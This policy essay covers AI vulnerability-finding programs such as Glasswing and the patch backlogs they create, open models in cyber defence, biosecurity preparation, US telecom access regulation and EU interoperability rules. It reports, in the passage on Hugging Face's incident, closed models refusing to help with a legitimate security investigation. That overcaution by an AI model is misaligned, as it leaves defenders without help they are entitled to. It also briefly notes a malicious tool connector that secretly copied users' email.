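Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

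Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

That was early in the project, but later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. In the previous eight weeks the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its count probably exaggerates the failure. Anthropic had made only 19% of the findings public, and the ledger omits some fixes. It also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in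 their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to make sense of its data.

Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But Microsoft, one of the world's richest software companies, fell behind. In a recording of a mid-May meeting obtained by ProPublica, a Microsoft manager said the model was finding bugs faster than engineers could patch them. In April alone it had found 231 serious bugs in SharePoint, a program that companies and governments use to share documents. Managers were treating 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up with the model. GLM-5.3, an open model that can build complete exploits, arrived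 about three months after that date. Microsoft had released patches for more than 600 flaws in July, a record.

Microsoft dealt with the most dangerous flaws first, which is normal practice. But attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and AI makes these combinations easier to find. A company that fixes every critical flaw and postpones the rest may therefore be less safe than it looks from its figures.

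False alarms also use up maintainers' scarce time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess.

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and attackers can work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to update. If a flaw takes a day to find, two weeks to patch and 45 days to reach most users, a model that finds it instantly shortens the whole process by less than 2%.

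Industrial equipment is even harder to update. A water company often can't shut down its control systems to install a patch, and it may have to wait for the manufacturer of an ageing machine to write one.

So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Glasswing found. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 it had tracked. The others may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. The ledger also shows that different people increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic had marked two findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this overlap would favour the defender, but only if the defender fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it too.

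### Who was left out

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the project in April, promised members access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Only about 4% of the total was therefore cash for maintainers, who do the slowest part of the work, though they could also use some of the credits for patching. In August the company added $35 million in credits for open-source developers fixing flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

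JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group given access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to S&P Global. Makers of industrial control systems complained of being overlooked, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), although hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted such systems in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access in April. When CISA later got the model, the White House had set no clear rules for using it, according to Defense One (2026).

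Anthropic filled some of these gaps in June by inviting about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred members would be at most 0.1% of that number.

An access program with a few well-chosen members can protect a large share of the world's software, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, all its customers can install the patch. Those members can't do much about a badly configured hospital network or software that one factory wrote for itself twenty years ago. Defenders of such systems gain the most from wider access. In October Anthropic began offering qualifying security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, which helps those who can apply and wait for approval.

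### Open models in attack and defence

Security staff may not be able to wait for help during an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff switched to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. According to the disclosure, this let them trace the intruders' movements and the passwords and keys they had touched in hours instead of the usual days. The investigation covered more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. Hugging Face now advises others to have a model ready on their own machines, partly so that stolen credentials don't pass through another company's service. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, by a supporter of open models, describes a similar case. A closed coding tool refused to finish a security review, so the team completed it with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

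Much weaker open models can also help. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open, a piece of code containing one of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight spotted it. Fort's company, AISLE, sells its own system for finding flaws. Isolating the right code for the models made the task much easier, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that they also received detailed context and hints.

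In a follow-up test, Fort's team showed six of the models the repaired code three times each, and five wrongly reported a flaw at least once. An organisation with skilled staff could filter out such mistakes, but one without them might send more false reports to overworked maintainers.

Attackers have reportedly used open models too, as in the break-ins at South Korean banks. But counting known cases is a poor way to compare open and closed models, because a closed model's developer can check its records for signs of an attack, while nobody may learn which model a criminal ran on a private computer.

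The evidence on software therefore only partly supports the claim that wide access favors defenders. Wide access has helped people investigate attacks and find flaws, but the backlog of unfixed flaws is large enough that attackers with the same models could benefit first.

### Why biology favours the attacker

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A country facing a new virus has to detect it, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and persuade people to take it. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

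Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their reasoning suggests why such attacks are hard to defend against. The advantage shifts to defenders once they can block nearly every route of attack. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another. Respirators and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs work against many pathogens, which brings defenders closer to full coverage.

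How much AI helps attackers is less certain. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which compare how well novices do with a model and with only the internet. They can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, so they test participants on written plans or harmless laboratory tasks.

Models have improved since the two early experiments that found they gave no significant advantage over the internet. According to Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, OpenAI had concluded from its own tests by early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. We can't infer from that judgement, or from the safeguards other companies added that year, how many more people could succeed with a model than without one.

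Small trials can easily miss a large effect, because few novices succeed at difficult laboratory work. If 5% succeeded with the internet alone and a model doubled that to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 50 people that found no effect would be weak evidence of safety.

Governments can start on defences that take a long time to build before they know how large the effect is. Many of these defences would also help in a natural pandemic. Governments have a much better reason to wait for evidence before imposing restrictions that would seriously hinder science.

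### Using the lag to prepare

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths but thinks governments can't keep that ability scarce forever. The first developer to reach it may need a huge data centre, but a few years later someone may be able to run an equally capable model on a gaming computer. A permanent ban would require governments to watch ever smaller machines and ever more people, and it would become less effective over time.

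She calls the preparation time the lag provides an "adaptation buffer". AISI also says the lag gives defenders with access to closed models a chance to act. Delaying releases can lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts can too, because they let people begin preparing before the first model with a dangerous ability exists.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for this kind of preparation, which it calls adaptation and defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing how widely it has spread. Controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation avoids both problems, but somebody has to pay for it and carry it out.

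For software, the most useful spending is on the steps that are now slowest. Governments and companies could pay maintainers to check reports and write patches, make updates install automatically, and help utilities replace equipment that nobody can patch. They could also plan how to restore services after a major attack. The Trump administration has instead proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million in 2027, according to the Stimson Center.

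DNA synthesis screening is meant to stop a biological attack before it begins. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This works even against someone whose AI model has no safeguards, as long as they still need to buy the DNA. But it may fail if even one company doesn't check.

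Early detection limits the damage if prevention fails. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner lets the response start with 1/32 as many cases. It also leaves more time to distribute stockpiled protective equipment and adapt vaccines. Toner describes her list of such measures as a sketch and says specialists should choose the details.

### If the lag keeps shrinking

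The current lag of four to seven months in hacking capability is long enough for a patch that takes two weeks, but barely long enough to clear a backlog like SharePoint's, which Microsoft expected to last into August and beyond. It is far too short for replacing a water company's control systems or developing and distributing a vaccine.

If the lag fell to a month, companies with large security teams and automatic updates would be the most likely to be ready. Their customers would benefit, but small open-source projects, hospitals and utilities would be exposed, though they are among the defenders wide access is supposed to help. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were already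 close enough to the frontier to make restrictions on one closed model largely irrelevant.

The time available could also disappear suddenly. Toner worries that someone may discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this when it trained GLM-5.2's base model further to make GLM-5.3.

If the lag were very short, defenders would have to rely more on measures that work before anyone knows which flaw or pathogen an attacker will use. Programmers can rewrite old code in languages that rule out many common memory errors, companies can require a second proof of identity at login, and governments can stockpile respirators. None of these measures requires early access to a frontier model, but most take years, so a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear will start too late.

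Even then, Toner doesn't expect preparation to be enough in every case. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a danger of losing control of AI, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. Her proposal deals only with people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that act against everyone.

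## What telecom regulation shows about forcing a dominant firm to share

Governments can also spread a technology by ordering the company that controls it to share. The United States tried this on its telephone monopoly for half a century, in four different ways, and economists have measured some of the results. The monopoly argued that wider access would be dangerous, much as some AI developers do now, so regulators had to work out how to check its safety claims.

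The company was American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which headed a group called the Bell System. Its operating companies ran telephone networks, Western Electric made the equipment and Bell Laboratories did the research. In 1956 the group controlled 85% of local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance facilities, and made more than 90% of the country's telecom equipment, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

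### Attaching a device to the network

AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching any device the telephone company hadn't supplied. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the caller. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. In December 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator.

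According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that the cup distorted speech and that anyone using one might give any of 200 million people a bad call. The FCC found that the cup damaged no equipment. But the cup could muffle a caller's voice by up to 13 decibels, to about a twentieth of its power, and the FCC considered this a harm to the public. In December 1955, seven years after the complaint, the FCC sided with AT&T.

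The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that only the two people on the call could hear the distortion, and that cupping a hand round the mouthpiece might distort the sound even more. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

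The judges also thought the procedure was unfair. AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. Here the FCC had taken more than four years to decide after hearing final arguments. Some distributors had already stopped selling the Hush-A-Phone, so AT&T gained from the delay even though it eventually lost.

AT&T's revised terms still barred most devices that joined its network to another system. One was the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device switched the radio on whenever the telephone caller spoke. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966.

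AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole telephone system and so needed absolute control over every part. It said that outside equipment would make it unclear who had to fix a fault, and that the equipment's makers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban on outside equipment, for fear of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

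The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected outright AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices to its network. Nobody had shown that the danger to the network was substantial, and AT&T was keeping out harmless devices along with harmful ones while approving its own. The company could still refuse devices that caused actual harm, and it could set reasonable technical standards. If it improved the network, it could revise those standards, and owners of older devices would then have to adapt them or stop using them.

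AT&T used this permission to write another broad rule. Competitors complained to the FCC that the new terms barred customers' own equipment from sending the signals that control the network, such as dialling, even if the equipment was harmless. To plug in an outside device, customers had to rent a protective connector from the telephone company. In 1973 regulators from seventeen states studied 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had made telephone service worse, according to History of Computer Communications. But nobody can tell from that count whether outside equipment was more dangerous than AT&T's own without also counting the faults in AT&T's equipment.

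In 1975 the FCC adopted a lasting solution, known as Part 68 of its rules. Any company could make telephone equipment and register it as meeting published technical criteria, and the telephone company then had to let customers connect it. The criteria dealt with only four harms, which the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists:

- electrical hazards to telephone workers;
- damage to the telephone company's equipment;
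- faults in its billing equipment;
- worse service for anyone other than the user and the person on the other end of the call.

A telephone that sounded terrible could pass because the poor sound affected only the people using it. The appeals court had made the same distinction between private and public harm in 1956.

Few people outside the telephone companies understood the network well enough to write the criteria, so the FCC based the first ones largely on the companies' internal standards. AT&T still had much influence over what counted as safe, but it could no longer veto a particular competitor's product. Over the next 25 years, a competitive market developed, offering cheap telephones, modems and equipment for people with disabilities. Independent laboratories and standards bodies also appeared, and by 2000 the FCC was proposing to hand them most of its own work. The industry still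 agreed that the network needed protection and considered few of the rules' requirements unnecessary.

The main drawback was that the FCC couldn't update the criteria fast enough to keep up with new technology, though it revised them many times. It had to exempt some products case by case, including early equipment for broadband over telephone lines.

### Opening Bell's patents

In January 1949, while the Hush-A-Phone case was pending, the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied for AT&T, and the defense secretary wrote that the separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

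The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order both agreed to. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. About 58% were mainly useful in other industries, because Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor, had done wartime work and basic science as well as telephone research.

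Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if the licence is free, so citations are a rough record of who used Bell's technology. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technological field and number of earlier citations. The two groups were cited at almost the same rate from 1949 to 1954, but their rates diverged in 1955, by which time companies could have known that free licensing was coming.

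From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 times they probably would have without the decree. The increase amounts to about one extra citation for every eight patents over the six years, or roughly 1,000 in all. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32% more, and everyone else only 6% more.

To check whether a boom in electronics had produced the same pattern, the researchers also looked at four companies that gained nothing from the decree because they already had licensing deals with Bell. These companies made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, and their citations didn't rise. Bell built slightly less on its own patents after the decree, but the fall was less than a third as large as the other companies' gain.

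None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market that the lawsuit was about (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). This was probably because Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A competitor could now copy Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell the product to. Companies that wanted transistors for other purposes didn't have this problem.

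Publishing a model's weights resembles the 1956 decree in this respect. It should most help those in fields where the developer doesn't also control access to customers, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own records. It would be less help to a start-up trying to sell a rival assistant if the leading developer also controlled the phones or office software through which people use assistants.

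### Breaking up the company

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out competitors. AT&T competed with telephone makers, which needed to connect their phones to its lines, and with long-distance companies, which needed those lines to carry their calls the last few miles.

AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982, and it took effect on 1 January 1984. The local operating companies separated from AT&T and became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance provider equal access to their networks and couldn't make telephone equipment. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The Defense Department had opposed this plan as well, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to drop it.

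The new local companies soon began to buy from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in the five years to 1987. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, collect these figures and estimate the breakup's effect on invention by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't.

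Patenting by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the comparison group, or about 1,065 patents a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 31%. The new patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, or 107 patents a year, but its number of important patents did not fall. Many had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, then one of the best industrial laboratories in the world.

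Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a laboratory's basic science or secret military work may never be patented. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending in the industry also rose, so companies were probably not just filing more patents for the same inventions. Similarly, they found that patenting in oil technology rose by about 15% after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against competing refiners.

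The 1956 decree had given competitors Bell's designs but left Bell in control of the network. The 1984 breakup removed the reason to shut competitors out, since a local company that no longer made telephones gained nothing by refusing to connect a good telephone made by someone else. The breakup was also far more drastic than the decree, and the study can't separate the effect of splitting the company from the effect of the equal-access rule that came with it.

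### Renting out the local network

The breakup left each regional company with a near-monopoly on local calls, because few competitors could afford to run a second wire to every house. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ordered these companies to unbundle their local networks, which meant renting out the parts separately. A competitor could rent only the wire to a customer's home and supply the rest itself, or it could also rent the switch that routes calls and the links between exchanges, and sell telephone service without owning any network.

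The outcome then depended on the rent the incumbent could charge. The FCC chose a pricing method called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. The legal-education site Past Paper Hero's *Verizon Commc'ns Inc. v. FCC* explains that TELRIC based the price on what the equipment would cost in an efficient network built with current technology, keeping the exchanges where they were, rather than on what the incumbent had actually paid.

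Suppose a line cost $1,000 to install and an efficient company could now install one for $800. If the owner recovers the cost over ten years without interest, the annual rent is $100 based on the old cost and $80 under TELRIC. Supporters of TELRIC said a competitor shouldn't have to pay for the incumbent's outdated or wasteful equipment. Incumbents said they would never get back what they had spent.

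A less obvious problem is that the competitor can stop renting. Suppose there is an even chance that customers switch to mobile phones after five years and nobody rents the line again. The owner can then expect 7.5 years of rent on average. At $80 a year, that is $600, which doesn't cover even the efficient cost of $800. The rent would have to be about $107 a year to cover it. Regulators can allow for this risk by letting the owner recover its costs faster, but they have to guess how large the risk is.

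The incumbents challenged TELRIC, arguing that the "cost" on which the Act based rents could only mean the past cost of the particular equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the FCC's method in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002).

The FCC had more trouble defending its list of what incumbents must rent out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Supreme Court overturned part of the FCC's sharing rules in 1999. In 2002 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC couldn't order the same unbundling across the whole country without examining particular markets. The FCC also had to consider competition from other kinds of network, such as cable, according to LexPlug's case summary, *United States Telecom Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*.

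The FCC rewrote its rules, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down much of the new version in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). According to a Justice Department filing, the rejected rules included the duty to rent out switches for the mass market and some of the links between exchanges. Without cheap access to switches, a competitor could no longer rent a complete telephone service at TELRIC prices.

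The Supreme Court also limited the use of antitrust law to force sharing that year, in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A customer of AT&T, which rented local lines from Verizon, had sued Verizon for favouring its own orders over its competitors'. The Court held that breaching the 1996 Act's sharing duties was not in itself an antitrust offence. It warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and that courts were badly placed to supervise its terms.

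The FCC's replacement rules took effect in March 2005. In deciding what incumbents had to share, the FCC considered whether a competitor could profitably build its own facilities or get them from someone else, and weighed any handicap to the competitor against the costs of sharing, according to FindLaw's summary. The FCC said in a statement published by Light Reading that the tighter limits on sharing would encourage both incumbents and newcomers to invest.

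By the FCC's counts, competitors' share of American telephone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to nearly 20% in 2005, and then slipped. Much of the growth came from companies that rented the complete service, and their lines disappeared fastest when the rules changed. AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers in 2004. The following year, AT&T and MCI, another large competitor, each agreed to sell itself to one of the regional companies created by the 1984 breakup. Cable and mobile companies, which had their own networks, kept taking customers from the incumbents.

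### What sharing did to investment

Some regulators defended unbundling on the grounds that a newcomer could rent at first, win customers and then use the income to build its own network. Critics replied that a company with cheap access to someone else's network had little reason to build its own, and that an incumbent had little reason to improve lines its competitors could rent at cost.

In 2005, Jerry Hausman and Gregory Sidak reviewed unbundling in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand. They concluded that it had largely failed to deliver what regulators promised, and found little sign that renters went on to build their own networks. But five case studies can't show what would have happened without unbundling, and most of these programs were only a few years old.

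Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller used better data in a 2012 study, covering more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over a decade. They found that stronger access rules reduced investment by incumbents and by individual newcomers, although newcomers' total investment rose because there were more of them. They also found that regulators tended to demand more access after an incumbent had invested more. An incumbent that expects this has a reason to invest less.

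National averages can hide local differences, because companies decide street by street where to invest. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, studied the 5,587 local exchanges of BT, Britain's former monopoly, each of which connects the homes around it. They had quarterly figures on broadband customers from December 2005 to December 2009. One method compared how broadband use changed at the same exchange when newcomers arrived, and the other allowed for newcomers choosing promising places.

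Both methods gave similar results. Newcomers who installed their own equipment in BT's exchanges increased the number of households with broadband in the early years but not later, when most people who wanted it already had it. Cable, whose owner was never required to share its network, increased broadband use by more and kept increasing it.

The evidence on speed is more favourable. In a million tests from 2009, broadband was considerably faster on average at exchanges with newcomers, but all the improvement was on the newcomers' own lines, with no significant benefit for BT's customers. *Disentangling unbundling*, the consultancy Analysys Mason's comment on a draft, calls the gap unsurprising because the fastest newcomers had been the last to install equipment. Some of the difference may therefore come from newer equipment that BT would have installed eventually. Nardotto and colleagues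 had no data on prices, so they couldn't tell how much households saved.

Britain had an advantage over the United States because BT ran its local network through a separate division called Openreach. The regulator accepted BT's offer to set up the division in 2005, after years of complaints that BT was favouring itself. Nardotto and colleagues report no claims of discrimination from then until they wrote.

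The studies conflict less than they seem to, because access rules can reduce an incumbent's spending and still improve service if newcomers use their own equipment. The American companies that rented everything could offer little beyond a lower price, and they lost most of that advantage when the rent went up.

### Testing an AI company's safety claims

The attachment cases are the most useful precedent for AI. AT&T's safety argument had some basis, since a badly wired device could shock a repair worker. But AT&T also made money from the ban, and it used a real danger to justify keeping out harmless products. The FCC eventually named the harms, set criteria for them and let anyone who met the criteria connect. A government could similarly require an AI company that called some form of access too dangerous to say who outside the transaction that access would endanger, and to let outsiders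 test the claim.

Some features of Part 68 would carry over well to AI. Its list of harms left out those that fell only on the user, and regulators could update the technical criteria without changing the list. Part 68 also shows that the incumbent's knowledge needn't give it a permanent veto. The FCC borrowed AT&T's standards when nobody else had any, and independent experts appeared once there was a market for them. Independent expertise is further along in AI, where institutes such as AISI and CAISI can already test models.

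An AI test would be less conclusive. Engineers could measure the voltage a telephone put on the line, and the telephone would behave the same way in a customer's house. A model may have abilities that its testers fail to draw out, and further training can bring them out, as it did with GLM-5.3.

Mistakes about telephones were also easy to undo. If a device harmed the network, the telephone company could disconnect it, immediately if necessary. A section of Part 68, reproduced in a telephone manual on ManualsLib, then required the company to notify the customer, give them a chance to fix the problem and tell them how to complain. Most faults affected a few lines for a short time. The FCC could therefore demand evidence of harm before it allowed a ban, because a wrong guess would do little damage.

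Nobody can disconnect a model once it has been published. If wrongly approving a release could help someone start an epidemic, it makes sense to ask for more evidence of safety beforehand than the FCC asked of Carter. The telephone rule fits much better when an outside company uses a model through the developer's service, because the developer can still cut off the company's access.

The 1956 decree's good record doesn't show whether publishing secret AI weights is safe. Both kinds of sharing are irreversible, since AT&T couldn't take back a free licence. But the decree only removed the need to pay for inventions that anyone could already read about in Bell's public patents, whereas publishing secret weights gives people an ability they didn't have.

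In 1956 the Defense Department's warning about national security helped keep the Bell System together. No outside body tested that warning, as the FCC later tested the claims about attachments to the network. The 1984 breakup went ahead over similar security objections, and Bell's important patents did not decline. Patents don't measure military readiness, so this doesn't prove the objections were wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when officials say that only a large, unified company can protect the country.

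### Sharing a model that is soon obsolete

Unbundling is a poorer guide to AI policy. A copper wire to a house can last for decades, and in 1996 most houses had only one. Frontier models, by contrast, have competitors, and developers replace them quickly. For example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro just over three months after launching Kimi K3.

Regulators and courts work much more slowly than AI developers replace their models. The Hush-A-Phone's maker waited almost eight years from its complaint to the court's ruling, and the FCC took nine years after the 1996 Act to settle on rules for unbundling. If a leading model stays current for six months, about sixteen and eighteen generations of models would pass in those periods. By the time an order to share one named model was settled, that model could easily be obsolete. A standing duty that applied to each new model would be more practical,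 as long as someone could resolve disputes in weeks.

The FCC's 2005 test would also make it hard to justify forcing one AI company to share. A business that can't get acceptable terms from OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google, or run an open model a few months behind. The case for forced sharing would be stronger if all the leading companies refused, or if one company owned both a leading model and the only practical way to reach customers. Large computing clusters are closer to a local telephone network than models are, because they are expensive to duplicate and useful for several years.

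Setting a fair rent would be harder too. Suppose a developer hopes to earn back a model's cost over twelve months, but there is an even chance that a competitor makes the model obsolete after three. The developer can expect an average of 7.5 months of income, so the monthly rent has to be 60% higher than one-twelfth of the model's cost. In the telephone example, the same adjustment was 33%.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the research behind a model, which can cost far more than the final training run. TELRIC bases prices on what an efficient company would pay to build the same thing today, so it would leave out the cost of most of the pioneer's failed experiments, and the pioneer might be unable to pay for them. The 1956 decree threatened Bell less, because Bell was a regulated monopoly that could recover its research costs from telephone customers.

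Even a well-designed sharing rule could be judged differently in AI than in telecom. Watzinger and Schnitzer count a 19% rise in telecom patents as a success, and nearly everyone would agree. But Amodei and others who want frontier AI to advance more slowly would see a similar rise in frontier research as a danger, and they might welcome the fall in investment that Grajek and Röller found. A hospital that only wants a reliable supplier needs neither result, and the guaranteed right to connect under Part 68 is a better model for it than the patent decree or the breakup.

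## Interoperability and access mandates for AI companies

An interoperability or access mandate could require AI companies to hand over a customer's data and settings, support common standards for linking models to other software, open their operating systems and app stores to rival assistants, sell access to their models on equal terms, or license their models' outputs or weights. European regulators and an American court have already imposed some of these duties, mostly on Google, but none of their orders requires a frontier developer to sell its best model to a competitor.

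| Duty | Concentration it reduces | New risk | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable data and settings | Use, by making it easier to change supplier | A thief with one password can export years of private records | EU Data Act |
| Common connection standards | Use, especially of smaller developers' models | One flaw or malicious tool can affect many assistants | Model Context Protocol (voluntary) |
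| Access to operating systems and app stores | Use, and the power to decide which assistants people can reach | A rogue assistant can read screens and act in other apps | EU order on Android |
| Equal access to a paid model | Use, and part of the power to decide who gets it | Copiers gain a legal right to an account | None for frontier models |
| Compulsory licences for outputs or weights | Possession of weights, and some of the ability to build models | Thieves have more targets, and nobody can recall what a licensee publishes | None for frontier models |

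### Changing supplier and connecting tools

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. A contract can require no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It may charge only what the move costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the move.

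The Act covers software sold over the internet as well as storage and computing, so it probably covers many AI services. But it exempts the provider's trade secrets. A company that had adapted a closed model to its own work could take its documents, conversation records and training examples to a new supplier, but probably not the adapted weights. It would have to repeat the adaptation on the new model and check that the result was good enough.

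The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts further duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026 Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud gatekeepers, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. They have six months to comply. The Commission found that each service's technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and that both companies' investments in AI strengthen their position. However, the DMA's main interoperability duty applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, not to clouds. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has signalled more investigations of AI and cloud services and may extend the rules to let customers use competing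 clouds at the same time.

Connecting models to tools became easier without any law requiring it. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol. The owner of a calendar or database runs a small program that lists what the tool can do, and any assistant that follows the protocol can read the list and send requests in a fixed format. With a shared standard, ten assistants and 200 tools need 210 connectors instead of 2,000. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects.

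Companies agreed on this standard because all of them wanted their assistants to reach more tools. Because it is voluntary, a software company can support the protocol and still block a particular rival's assistant or leave out its own most useful functions. The protocol also makes it easier to connect harmful tools. In September 2025, security researchers found a connector for an email service that secretly sent its author a copy of every message. A law that fixed one version of the protocol could make such problems slower to repair, as happened with the FCC's telephone criteria. It would be safer to require a documented, open connection and let an industry body maintain the details.

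### Rival assistants on Android

About 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use Android, Google's operating system. Google's assistant, Gemini, can start at a spoken phrase, see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals free and equal access to eleven Android features. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups these features into ways to start an assistant, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act in other apps, and use of the phone's processing power and built-in models.

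Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, and must let several assistants listen for their own wake words by 1 August 2028. When it adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The built-in models include Gemini Nano, which rivals have a right to use on equal terms. This is the closest any of these rules comes to guaranteeing access to a model, but Gemini Nano is small enough to run on a phone and far less capable than frontier models.

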